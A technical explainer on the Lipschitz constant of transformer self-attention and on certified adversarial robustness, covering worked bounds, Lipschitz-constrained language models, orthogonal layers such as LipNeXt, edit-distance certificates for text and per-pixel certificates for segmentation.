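A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. To set the weights for one token, the layer multiplies the vectors by two learned matrices, giving a "query" for that token and a "key" for every token, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. Softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer multiplies the vectors by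 a third matrix to get the "values" it averages, so both the values and their weights depend on the input.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that dot-product self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant. An example with two tokens shows why. Suppose each token is a single number, all the learned weights are 1, the first token is 0 and the second is R. The first token's scores are 0 × 0 and 0 × R, which are equal, so both tokens get a weight of one half and the first token's output is R/2.

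Now move the first token to a small number h. Its scores become h² and hR, and the second token's weight rises from ½ to about ½ + hR/4. Since the second token has the value R, this raises the output by hR²/4. The first token's own value has also risen by h, and it still has about half the weight, which adds h/2. The first output therefore changes with the first token at the rate

1/2 + R²/4.

The rate is 25.5 at R = 10 and 2,500.5 at R = 100. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 raises the other token's weight from 50% to 73% and the output from 50 to about 73. Since R can be arbitrarily large, no number L bounds the rate for every R.

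The term R²/4 is the variance of the two tokens under the attention weights. Kim and colleagues show more generally that a token at zero attends equally to all the others, and its output's rate of change grows with their spread. The proof holds for every p-norm, and adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't prevent this growth. The growth comes from the size of the tokens, not the length of the sequence, which is only two in this example.

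The steep region is narrow, though, so random sampling would usually miss it. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 puts nearly all the weight on the second token, and the rate falls from 2,500.5 to about 0.46.

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant on inputs whose token vectors have length at most some fixed R. Most transformers meet this condition because they normalise tokens before attention. RMSNorm, for example, rescales each vector to a fixed length and then multiplies its entries by learned factors. In *How Smooth Is Attention?*, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) therefore treat R as a property of the trained network and study how the constant depends on R and on the number of tokens, n.

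The proven upper bound for n tokens is C√n, where C depends on R and the layer's weights. A simple example shows where the √n can come from. Suppose 1,024 tokens all give nearly all their weight to the same token. Moving that token by 0.01 moves all 1,024 outputs by 0.01, so the whole sequence moves a Euclidean distance of √1,024 × 0.01 = 0.32, which is 32 times the original change. If we instead measure a change by the token that moves most, the amplification is 1, because no output moves further than the input did. In this example, the dependence on length comes entirely from the choice of distance.

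The √n growth eventually stops. Tokens of limited size have scores of limited size, so in a long enough sequence no single token can receive most of the attention weight. Castin and colleagues give a bound for this case that doesn't depend on n but grows with R like R²e^(CR²). If C were 1, doubling R from 2 to 4 would raise that expression from about 218 to about 140 million. They also construct inputs whose local constant grows in the same way, with a smaller number in the exponent, so a better proof could not remove the exponential growth.

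Castin and colleagues computed the local Lipschitz constant of attention in two language models, BERT and GPT-2. The constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) on text extracts, where n is the number of tokens, and as √n on inputs they designed to make it large. Going from 256 tokens to 4,096 would thus double the constant on ordinary text and quadruple it in the worst case. They proved similar bounds for masked attention, which text generators use so that each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

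They also found that, at a fixed length and with very large tokens, the local constant is at most C√n at almost every input, where C no longer depends on R. The exceptions are special configurations, like the token at exactly zero, where several tokens tie for attention. This helps explain how a layer with no global constant can behave well on typical inputs. It gives little assurance against an attacker, who can look for inputs close to a tie.

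*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes a new local bound for transformers that addresses the same dependence on how attention is spread. With two tokens that have weights p and 1 − p, the sensitivity of the weights to the scores is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when one token has 99% of the weight, so a bound that uses the actual weights can be much tighter than one that assumes the worst split. A better general constant for softmax tightens the bound less. Luo and colleagues give its exact value as ½, where some earlier work had used 1. Replacing 1 with ½ could shrink a product bound over twelve layers by a factor of at most 4,096.

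All the bounds that rely on a limited R start after normalisation. Normalisation keeps attention's constant finite, but the normalisation layer itself has an unbounded slope. A vector of length 0.001 and its opposite are 0.002 apart. Dividing each by its length puts them 2 apart, a thousandfold increase, and shorter vectors give larger factors. Brau and colleagues note that standard layer normalisation has the same fault when the entries of a token are nearly equal.

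### Attention layers with a finite constant

In their L2 attention, Kim and colleagues changed a token's score for another token to minus the squared distance between query and key, so tokens attend most to those near them. In the two-token example, the token at R now gets a weight proportional to e^(−R²), which is hardly any weight, even though its value is still large. The first output's rate of change with respect to the first token is at most about 1.3 for any R.

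This works only if the layer uses the same matrix for queries and keys. With two arbitrary matrices, L2 attention is not Lipschitz either.

The upper bound for L2 attention depends on the length of the text. For Euclidean distance, it contains the factor √N(4w + 1), where N is the number of tokens and w solves we^(w+1) = N − 1. For 1,024 tokens, w is about 4.44 and the factor is about 600, before accounting for the layer's weights and width. If distance is measured by the largest single change, the corresponding factor grows with the logarithm of N and is only about 18. L2 attention has a finite constant over all inputs of a given length, which standard attention lacks, but its guarantee weakens as the text gets longer. Experiments by Kim and colleagues suggest that the constant itself grows this way, not just the bound they could prove.

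In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) redesigned the whole vision transformer. They replaced the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, so a vector's length can't increase the score. They replaced layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the spread. They also put a weight on each residual connection, the shortcut that adds a layer's input to its output.

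A cosine requires dividing by the vectors' lengths, which again causes trouble when those lengths are near zero. The LipsFormer proof adds a small number ε before dividing, so its bound contains the factor 1/√ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶, that factor is 1,000 for each attention layer. The official code sets ε to 0, so the proof gives no finite bound for it. This matters less for Qi and colleagues' purpose, which was more stable training rather than certificates.

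### Training a language model under a fixed bound

LipsFormer controls its weight matrices when training starts but doesn't limit them afterwards. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) credits Newhouse and colleagues (2025) with methods designed to enforce such limits during training while keeping accuracy high. Newhouse's team trained language models with a Lipschitz bound that held after every training step.

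The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, affects how large the weights can grow. The usual one, AdamW, can make an update with a large spectral norm. Muon reshapes each update so that its spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ controls the strength of the decay. With Muon and weight decay together, a matrix with spectral norm w has a norm of at most w(1 − ηλ) + η after one step, which equals w when w = 1/λ. A matrix whose norm starts below 1/λ therefore never exceeds that limit, which is 10 when λ = 0.1.

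*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same fact to bound a whole classifier by multiplying the limits for its layers. Like any product bound, it can be very loose. For example, ten layers with a limit of 10 each give a bound of 10¹⁰. Converting the bound to the largest-single-change distance multiplies it by a further √d, where d is the number of input values. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55.

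Newhouse's team also tried limits more selective than spectral normalisation, which divides the whole matrix by its spectral norm and so shrinks the weak directions along with the strong ones. The team's "spectral soft cap" mainly shrinks the strong ones. It replaces each stretch factor x by x − αx³ and then adds α times the cube of the result. With α = 0.1, a factor of 0.5 stays at 0.499, but a factor of 2 drops to 1.37. This requires only matrix multiplications, without finding each stretch factor separately.

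In a sweep of 2,400 training runs on small image classifiers and small transformers, Muon gave lower error and smaller Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. The team also attacked two of the image classifiers, each about 45% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images. As the attacks grew, the classifier with a bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

For the transformers, the team had to change the architecture too. An ordinary residual connection computes x + block(x), which can double the Lipschitz constant even when the block's constant is 1. After 24 such connections the bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million. The team instead used a weighted average, with weight 23/24 on x and 1/24 on the block, so the constant stays at 1 if every block's constant is 1. They also removed layer normalisation and shrank the attention scores. They divided the attention output by 3 because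 a change in the input affects the queries, keys and values at once.

They measured each token by its root mean square (RMS), the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries, and measured a sequence by its largest token. With this distance, the attention bound doesn't depend on sequence length. The bound is 1 when the queries, keys and values all have an RMS of at most 1, and otherwise it can grow with the product of their sizes. Delattre and Cao had asked for a useful attention layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1. This layer comes close, but only for tokens of limited size and in a distance that ignores how many tokens change.

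The first language model had 2 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it was right 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, although the team cautions that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

The larger models had 145 million parameters and predicted the next token of internet text. This is a harder task, with tens of thousands of possible tokens instead of a few dozen characters, so its accuracies can't be compared with the 60%.

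| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| LipsFormer, retrained by the team | None during training | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |

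Matching the baseline took four times as much text and a bound with 265 digits. The small bound is also not quite exact, because the team ran spectral normalisation for only two iterations and the weights exceeded their limits by about 10%. A strict bound would be somewhat above 10 unless it were recomputed from the final weights.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ implies

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is only an upper limit on how much the network can amplify changes in its input. The true constant could be 100 or a million, and the bound would still be correct.

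Much of the excess comes from how the calculation treats attention. It first bounds the size of the tokens at each layer, then uses those sizes to bound attention's slope. With weight norms up to 16, a block could enlarge a token by a factor of up to about 16 × 16, or 256. Averaging the block in with weight 1/24 reduces the possible growth to a factor of about 11 per connection, which compounds over 24 connections to 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵. The calculation therefore allows for tokens of that size near the end of the network, and attention's bound grows with the square of the size. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry the team saw in the model was 160, while the ordinary baseline reached 148,480.

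The small entries suggest that the bound is very loose, and they may explain why the model trained stably without layer normalisation. An unconstrained version of the same architecture diverged. But the entries were measured on ordinary text, which an attacker need not use, and they show how large the model's internal numbers are, not how fast they change as the input changes.

The bound is useless as a certificate. Dividing any realistic margin by 10²⁶⁴ gives a radius far below 10⁻⁴⁵, roughly the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent. The team suggests that progress will need either a different architecture or something better than a global bound. A local bound, for example, could use the sizes that tokens can reach near a given input.

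Brau and colleagues, reviewing the redesigned transformers in 2026, judge them better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

### Counting edits instead of measuring lengths

Even if someone built a transformer with a small Lipschitz constant, they would still need to say which changes to a text the certificate covers. The certificate argument works with any distance for which one can bound each layer, and Brau and colleagues point out that it doesn't require images or Euclidean distance. The obvious candidate for text is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which counts insertions, deletions and replacements.

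A simple classifier shows how a network can have a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. It slides a five-character window along the text, gives each window a score between 0 and 1 for each class, and adds up the scores. Replacing one character affects at most five windows. Inserting one creates at most five new windows and destroys at most four, while the rest shift but keep their contents. Deleting one does the reverse. One edit therefore changes each class's total by at most 5, and the gap between two classes by at most 10. If the leading class is ahead by 25, two edits cannot change the answer.

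LipsLev, a text classifier by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies this idea to a network with several layers. After the first layer, the sequence consists of vectors that can change by any amount, so counting whole edits no longer works. According to Brau and colleagues, LipsLev uses an extension of Levenshtein distance that makes it possible to bound every layer's Lipschitz constant. A single run of the network then certifies robustness to a number of edits. They call it a first step in bringing Lipschitz certificates to language.

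The computation saved by not checking every variant grows quickly with the radius. A text of 100 characters from an alphabet of 27 has about 5,300 variants within one edit, few enough for a computer to check them all, and roughly 14 million within two edits.

But edit distance tracks spelling, and a small change in spelling can reverse the meaning. "The patient is now stable" and "The patient is not stable" differ by one letter. If they should get different labels, a classifier with a certified radius of one edit at either sentence must get one of them wrong. "The patient's condition has stopped changing" means much the same as the first sentence but is more than a dozen edits away, so no small radius covers it. Edit distance therefore suits typing errors and attacks that disguise words by misspelling them, but not paraphrase.

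Embedding distance, the distance between the vectors that represent the tokens, is an unreliable measure of difference in meaning. Models learn these vectors largely from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "hot" and "cold", which appear in similar contexts, can have vectors that are close together. If one compares two texts position by position, adding a word at the start also shifts every later word and produces a large distance, though the meaning may hardly change.

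Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token. If the nearest other token is 0.8 away and the certified radius is 0.1, the certificate is true but covers no other text. The units are also as arbitrary as they are for pixels. Doubling every embedding and halving the next layer's weights doubles the certified radius without changing any predictions.

### Certifying generated text

Newhouse's 145-million-parameter generative language model has a small proven bound, so we can estimate what that bound could certify. The model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2 family models. Suppose we measure the output by its RMS, as the team does inside the network. The smallest change in the scores that closes a margin of M has a Euclidean length of M/√2, which is an RMS of M/317 over 50,257 entries. With a Lipschitz constant of 10, the certified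 radius is M/3,170.

For a margin of 5, the certified radius is about 0.0016. The team normalises its token embeddings to an RMS of 1, so two unrelated tokens are about 1.41 apart. Swapping one for the other changes the input by nearly 900 times that radius. The bound of 10 is remarkably small compared with 10²⁶⁴, but it can't guarantee that the model's next token stays the same when one unrelated word in the prompt changes. Bounding the difference between each pair of scores directly, instead of the RMS of all of them, might give a much larger radius.

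Certifying a whole reply is harder than certifying one token. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, every choice in the reply must be certified, and the reply's radius is the smallest radius among them. A single near-tie between two synonyms in a 200-token reply would bring it close to zero, even if either word would do equally well. If the model samples its tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, even an unchanged prompt can give different replies, so the guarantee would have to cover probabilities instead of exact words. Most users care about whether the reply stays true or harmless, and certifying that would require a reliable score for truth or harm with a known Lipschitz constant.

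## Training networks whose constant is fixed in advance

Lipschitz certificates have been most successful for image classifiers whose designers fix the constant at 1 before training. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is 1 at any depth, but it gives useful radii only if the network's true constant is also close to 1.

### Matrices that keep every length

The simplest way to limit a layer's Lipschitz constant is spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for training image generators. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, estimated by power iteration. After this division, the matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second leaves the first unchanged and divides the second by 6. Ten such layers would shrink the second coordinate by a factor of about 60 million.

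The product bound can also stay loose after normalisation. In the earlier pair of layers that undo each other, one doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Once normalised, each layer leaves one coordinate unchanged and divides the other by four, so together they divide both by four. The true constant is then ¼ but the bound is 1, which makes the certified radii a quarter of what the true constant would allow.

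Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they preserve the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound for a stack of them is exact.

Ordinary gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Cisse and colleagues (2017) added a penalty that grows as the matrix departs from orthogonality, but training has to trade this penalty off against the classification loss, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with the right step size, is the same as one round of an older orthogonalisation algorithm. Each round replaces a stretch factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

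Most later methods build the constraint into the layer. Training updates an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer uses an orthogonal matrix computed from θ. Trockman and Kolter (2021) computed the orthogonal matrix with the Cayley transform.

1. Subtract the transpose of θ from θ. The result, A, has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
2. Add A to the identity matrix I to get rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Subtract it from I to get rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
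3. Invert I + A, which gives rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
4. Multiply I − A by that inverse. The result, W, has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

Both rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W is a rotation, by about 53 degrees. The recipe works in any dimension because Av is perpendicular to v for every vector v. By Pythagoras, (I + A)v and (I − A)v both have squared length ‖v‖² + ‖Av‖². W maps one of these vectors to the other, so it preserves lengths.

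Among other layers, SOC takes the matrix exponential of A, LOT multiplies θ by an inverse matrix square root, and BRO builds a reflection. Prach and Lampert's AOL layer needs no inverse or iteration, because it only divides each column of θ by a number computed from that column's dot products with all the columns. For the matrix that triples one coordinate and halves the other, this gives the identity. If the columns are not perpendicular, AOL shrinks some directions more than necessary, though *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) notes that such layers end up nearly orthogonal after training.

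Published scores make it hard to tell which layer is best. Prach (2025) points out in *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* that longer training and more parameters generally improve results, and that papers differ in both. Prach and three co-authors therefore compared seven kinds of layer on certified accuracy, memory and training time. Brau, one of those co-authors, and his colleagues decline to rank the layers in their 2026 tutorial because the choice depends on the available memory and computation, the architecture and the target radius.

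The differences between methods may also be small. Lai and colleagues (2025) reported CIFAR-10 results for seven methods, all trained with extra computer-generated images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%.

### Activations that keep lengths too

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of a change in its input, but ReLU can shrink it. Suppose two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, and these change by 0.3 and 0.4, a change of length 0.5. The second neuron's input stays negative, so ReLU blocks the 0.4 and the output changes by only 0.3. ReLU shrinks gradients in the same way during backpropagation. After many layers, the network's slope can be far below the 1 that the bound allows.

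MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Because it at most swaps the two values, a small change to the input changes the output by the same length. MaxMin is the simplest case of GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019 and which can also sort larger groups.

The function |x| shows the difference between MaxMin and ReLU. In the MaxMin network, the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, and MaxMin turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both weight matrices have spectral norm 1, so the product bound equals the true constant, 1. With the same limit on the norms, the two-neuron ReLU version gives only |x|/2.

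ReLU can work in a residual layer, which adds its input to its output. The CPL layer of Meunier and colleagues (2022) subtracts a suitably scaled ReLU term from its input. In one dimension it can compute x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

In a network of square orthogonal matrices and MaxMin activations, the Jacobian is orthogonal at almost every input, so the Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Real networks shrink some perturbations where they pool values or reduce the number of outputs. Even when the constant is exactly 1, the certified radius is often smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because the direction in which the margin falls fastest usually changes between the input and the boundary.

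Prach also proved that the usual activation has a theoretical weakness and designed a replacement that avoids it. The replacement barely improved robust accuracy, so the activation is probably not the main bottleneck.

Training still has to produce wide margins. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot widen them by scaling up its logits, so the loss function has to penalize narrow margins explicitly. One common method subtracts √2 times the target radius from the correct class's score before computing the loss. For a radius of 36/255 this is 0.2, so the loss on an example stays substantial until the correct class leads by more than 0.2. The EMMA loss, which Hu and colleagues use, sets this offset according to each image's closest rival class.

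### The trouble with convolutions

Few convolution kernels preserve the length of every input. If a single-channel kernel has two weights, a and b, one pixel of value 1 produces the outputs a and b, so a² + b² must equal 1. Two neighbouring pixels of value 1 produce a, a + b and b, whose squares add up to 2 + 2ab. The input's squared length is 2, so ab must be 0. One of the weights is therefore zero, and the convolution at most shifts the image and reverses its sign.

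Hu and colleagues state this as a theorem for square kernels of any size, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges. The theorem also requires the kernel to be sufficiently smaller than the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, a kernel with weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserves every length even though it isn't a shift. Their certificates are unaffected, because they rely only on shifts preserving lengths.

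Using several channels gives more freedom, since a convolution can mix the channels as well as shift them. The Fourier transform splits an image into frequencies, and a wrap-around convolution acts on each frequency with its own matrix. Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to each of these matrices. Converting the result back would give a kernel as large as the image, so the network does the multiplication in frequency space. Each layer therefore needs a Fourier transform and its inverse, both during and after training. SOC avoids the Fourier transform but computes a series of repeated convolutions for every input.

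### What kept the networks small

The computation needed to invert a matrix or take its square root grows with the cube of the matrix's width. A network with built-in orthogonal layers repeats this operation for every layer at every training step and also computes gradients through it, whereas an ordinary layer uses its weight matrix directly.

Low-precision arithmetic caused another problem. Large models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits, because it is fast and saves memory. LiResNet, a 2023 design, estimates the constant of each block by power iteration during training and penalises the product of these constants in its loss, rather than fixing the constant at 1. Hu and colleagues found that its numbers occasionally overflowed in bfloat16 on ImageNet, so they had to train it in 32-bit arithmetic. BRONet, from 2025, uses Fourier transforms and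 therefore complex numbers, which common training software supports only in formats that take about as much memory and computation as 64-bit arithmetic.

Adding parameters also brought little benefit. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, a network of SLL layers with 1.1 billion parameters has a certified accuracy of 23.2% at radius 36/255, while BRONet gets 29.0% with 75 million. 1-Lipschitz networks had therefore reached a billion parameters before LipNeXt, but LipNeXt made that size much more useful.

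### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues released in January 2026, stores the orthogonal matrices directly and changes the optimiser to keep them orthogonal. The optimiser computes the ordinary gradient and removes the part that would change the lengths of the columns or the angles between them. The remaining part describes a small rotation. The optimiser converts it to a rotation matrix with a matrix exponential and multiplies the weights by that matrix.

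An exact exponential would take too much computation, but at the low learning rates of large models the rotations are tiny, so a few terms of its series are enough. Suppose the update, A, has rows (0, 0.02) and (−0.02, 0). Multiplying the weights by I + A lengthens every vector by 0.02%, and ten thousand steps would make them more than seven times as long. Adding the next term, A²/2, reduces the error per step to two parts in 100 million, so the total error after ten thousand steps is only 0.02%. LipNeXt uses two to four terms beyond the identity, depending on the size of the update, and computes the full exponential only for large ones. An update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

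The remaining errors accumulate, so after every pass through the data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. To make training steadier, it also uses a version of Lookahead, which every few steps returns to an earlier set of weights and moves halfway from there to the current ones. Averaging two orthogonal matrices generally gives a matrix that isn't orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead adds up the small rotations made since the earlier weights and applies half of the total.

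LipNeXt captures spatial patterns with shifts instead of convolutions. Each block shifts one sixteenth of its channels one position to the left, another sixteenth to the right, another up and another down, and leaves the remaining three-quarters in place. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose reverses the mixing afterwards, so that successive blocks shift different combinations of channels. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation. Information moves one position per block, so it can cross much of the image in 32 blocks.

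Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, which preserves the total length. Filling the gap with zeros would discard those values. Since wrapping hides where the edges are, each block also adds learned numbers that mark positions.

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so small changes keep their length. With β = 0.5 and a rotation before and after, it can do the same as MaxMin. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) gives (−2/√2, 4/√2), its difference and sum each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back gives (3, 1), the original pair sorted with the larger value first. LipNeXt uses β = 0.75.

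At the end, the network reduces each channel to the square root of the sum of its squared values over all positions. This operation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas averaging over 64 positions would have a constant of only 1/8.

Hu and colleagues removed or changed these parts one at a time in a 256-million-parameter model. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6% without any shifts, and to 67.4% when every channel shifted, possibly because the network then loses track of absolute position. Other changes lowered it much less, to 72.3% without the end-of-pass correction, 72.4% without Lookahead and 72.7% with MaxMin. They report a single figure for each setting, so some of these smaller differences could be chance variation between training runs.

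### LipNeXt's accuracy and training cost

As of October 2026, LipNeXt appears to have the highest certified accuracy of any deterministic method at most of the Euclidean radii researchers usually test. The table compares it with BRONet, the strongest earlier design at a radius of 36/255. All values are percentages, and "generated" means the training set included computer-generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | At 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
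|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
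| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 256 million | 62.1 | 51.2 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
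| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 64 million | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |

When trained without generated images, LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy than a BRONet of about the same size at every certified radius, and its lead is widest at the larger radii. Enlarging LipNeXt helps mostly at small radii. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters on CIFAR-10 raised ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6. When trained with generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters added 4.5 points of ordinary accuracy but only 0.6 points of certified accuracy at 72/255.

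Some older networks have higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt at large radii. On CIFAR-10 without generated data, AOL reaches 49.0% at radius 108/255 and SLL reaches 47.1%, compared with 45.9% for LipNeXt. Their ordinary accuracy is much lower than LipNeXt's, at 71.6% for AOL and 73.3% for SLL.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate models for radius 36/255 and radius 1. Training times are given in minutes per pass through the data on one machine with eight H100 processors. The 2-billion-parameter model was trained on two machines, so its time is converted to the one-machine equivalent.

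| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Minutes per pass | Ordinary / certified at 36/255 | Ordinary / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

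The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt trains faster per pass than BRONet, although it has twelve times as many parameters. LipNeXt's gain in certified accuracy is more modest. At radius 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained on the same data, but only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images.

Hu and colleagues describe the gains from size as non-saturating. They tested this on 400 ImageNet classes, measuring certified accuracy at radius 1. With 32 layers, each doubling of the parameters by widening the network added between 1.6 and 2.0 percentage points, up to a billion parameters. Increasing the depth from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but increasing it further to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%.

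LipNeXt broke the earlier plateau, but increasing model size alone brings slow progress. On the full ImageNet, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 percentage points. If every doubling added as much, reaching 50% would take about 21 more doublings, or roughly two million times as many parameters.

Low precision can also weaken the guarantee. In bfloat16, the entries 0.6 and 0.8 of the Cayley example become 0.6016 and 0.8008, and the matrix's spectral norm rises to 1.0016. If 32 layers all had this error, the network's constant could be about 1.05, and the certified radii would have to shrink by 5% to remain strictly valid. Brau and colleagues point out more generally that the validity of LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

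### Constraining several layers together

Limiting each layer separately rules out some networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, such as the two-neuron ReLU network for |x|, where each of the two weight matrices has spectral norm √2. LipSDP can certify that this network is 1-Lipschitz by considering the layers together, but only after training. In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) construct the weights so that the same kind of matrix condition LipSDP uses holds throughout training.

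They factor the large matrix in the condition as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular and D consists of separate blocks along the diagonal. The condition holds if no block has a negative eigenvalue. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), the blocks are the numbers a and c − b²/a, so one can choose a positive a first and then, given b, a c large enough that c − b²/a is not negative. The method works through the network in the same way, and each block limits the next set of weights.

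In the |x| network, the first matrix uses up the allowance in the direction where one neuron rises as the other falls, but leaves plenty in the direction where the two rise or fall together. The last matrix uses only that second direction, so the recipe can get arbitrarily close to |x|. With separate limits on these two ReLU layers, the network can get no closer than |x|/2.

The recipe uses matrix square roots. Juston and colleagues replace these with Cholesky factors, which take about an eighth of the computation, and they prove that the factors can represent the same networks.

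The LDLT experiments used networks with four hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets from the public UCI repository. The plain version of LDLT had a mean accuracy of 72.2%, about the same as Sandwich layers, a 2023 design, but its certified accuracy at a radius of 72/255 was only 42.9%. The residual version of LDLT reached a certified accuracy of 52.9%, higher than the 49.8% for SLL, the most closely related method, but lower than the 55.9% for Sandwich.

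The radii are also harder to interpret here than for images. A radius of 72/255 refers to pixel brightness, but its meaning for a column of blood pressures depends on how the column is rescaled. Juston and colleagues only outline a convolutional version of LDLT, so it has no image results to compare with LipNeXt's.

### Certifying every pixel

Segmentation is harder than classification because the network has to label every pixel, for example as road, car or pedestrian. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a 1-Lipschitz version of DeepLabV3, a standard convolutional segmentation network, and certified how many pixels an attacker could change.

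Each pixel has its own margin and therefore its own certified radius. An attacker who wants to change the labels of several pixels must split one budget among them. The scores of different pixels are separate coordinates of the output, so the squares of the required changes add up. Massena and colleagues find the worst case by sorting the pixels by radius and counting how many of the smallest squared radii add up to no more than the squared budget. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attack of size 0.1 could change the labels of at most 100 pixels, out of about a million in a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

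They compared this with SegCertify, a form of randomised smoothing, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They measured accuracy as the share of pixels that are certifiably correct, counting pixels that SegCertify leaves undecided as wrong.

| Attack size | Method | Network runs per image | Certified pixel accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 81.8% | about 0.1 s |
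| 0.1 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 1 | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
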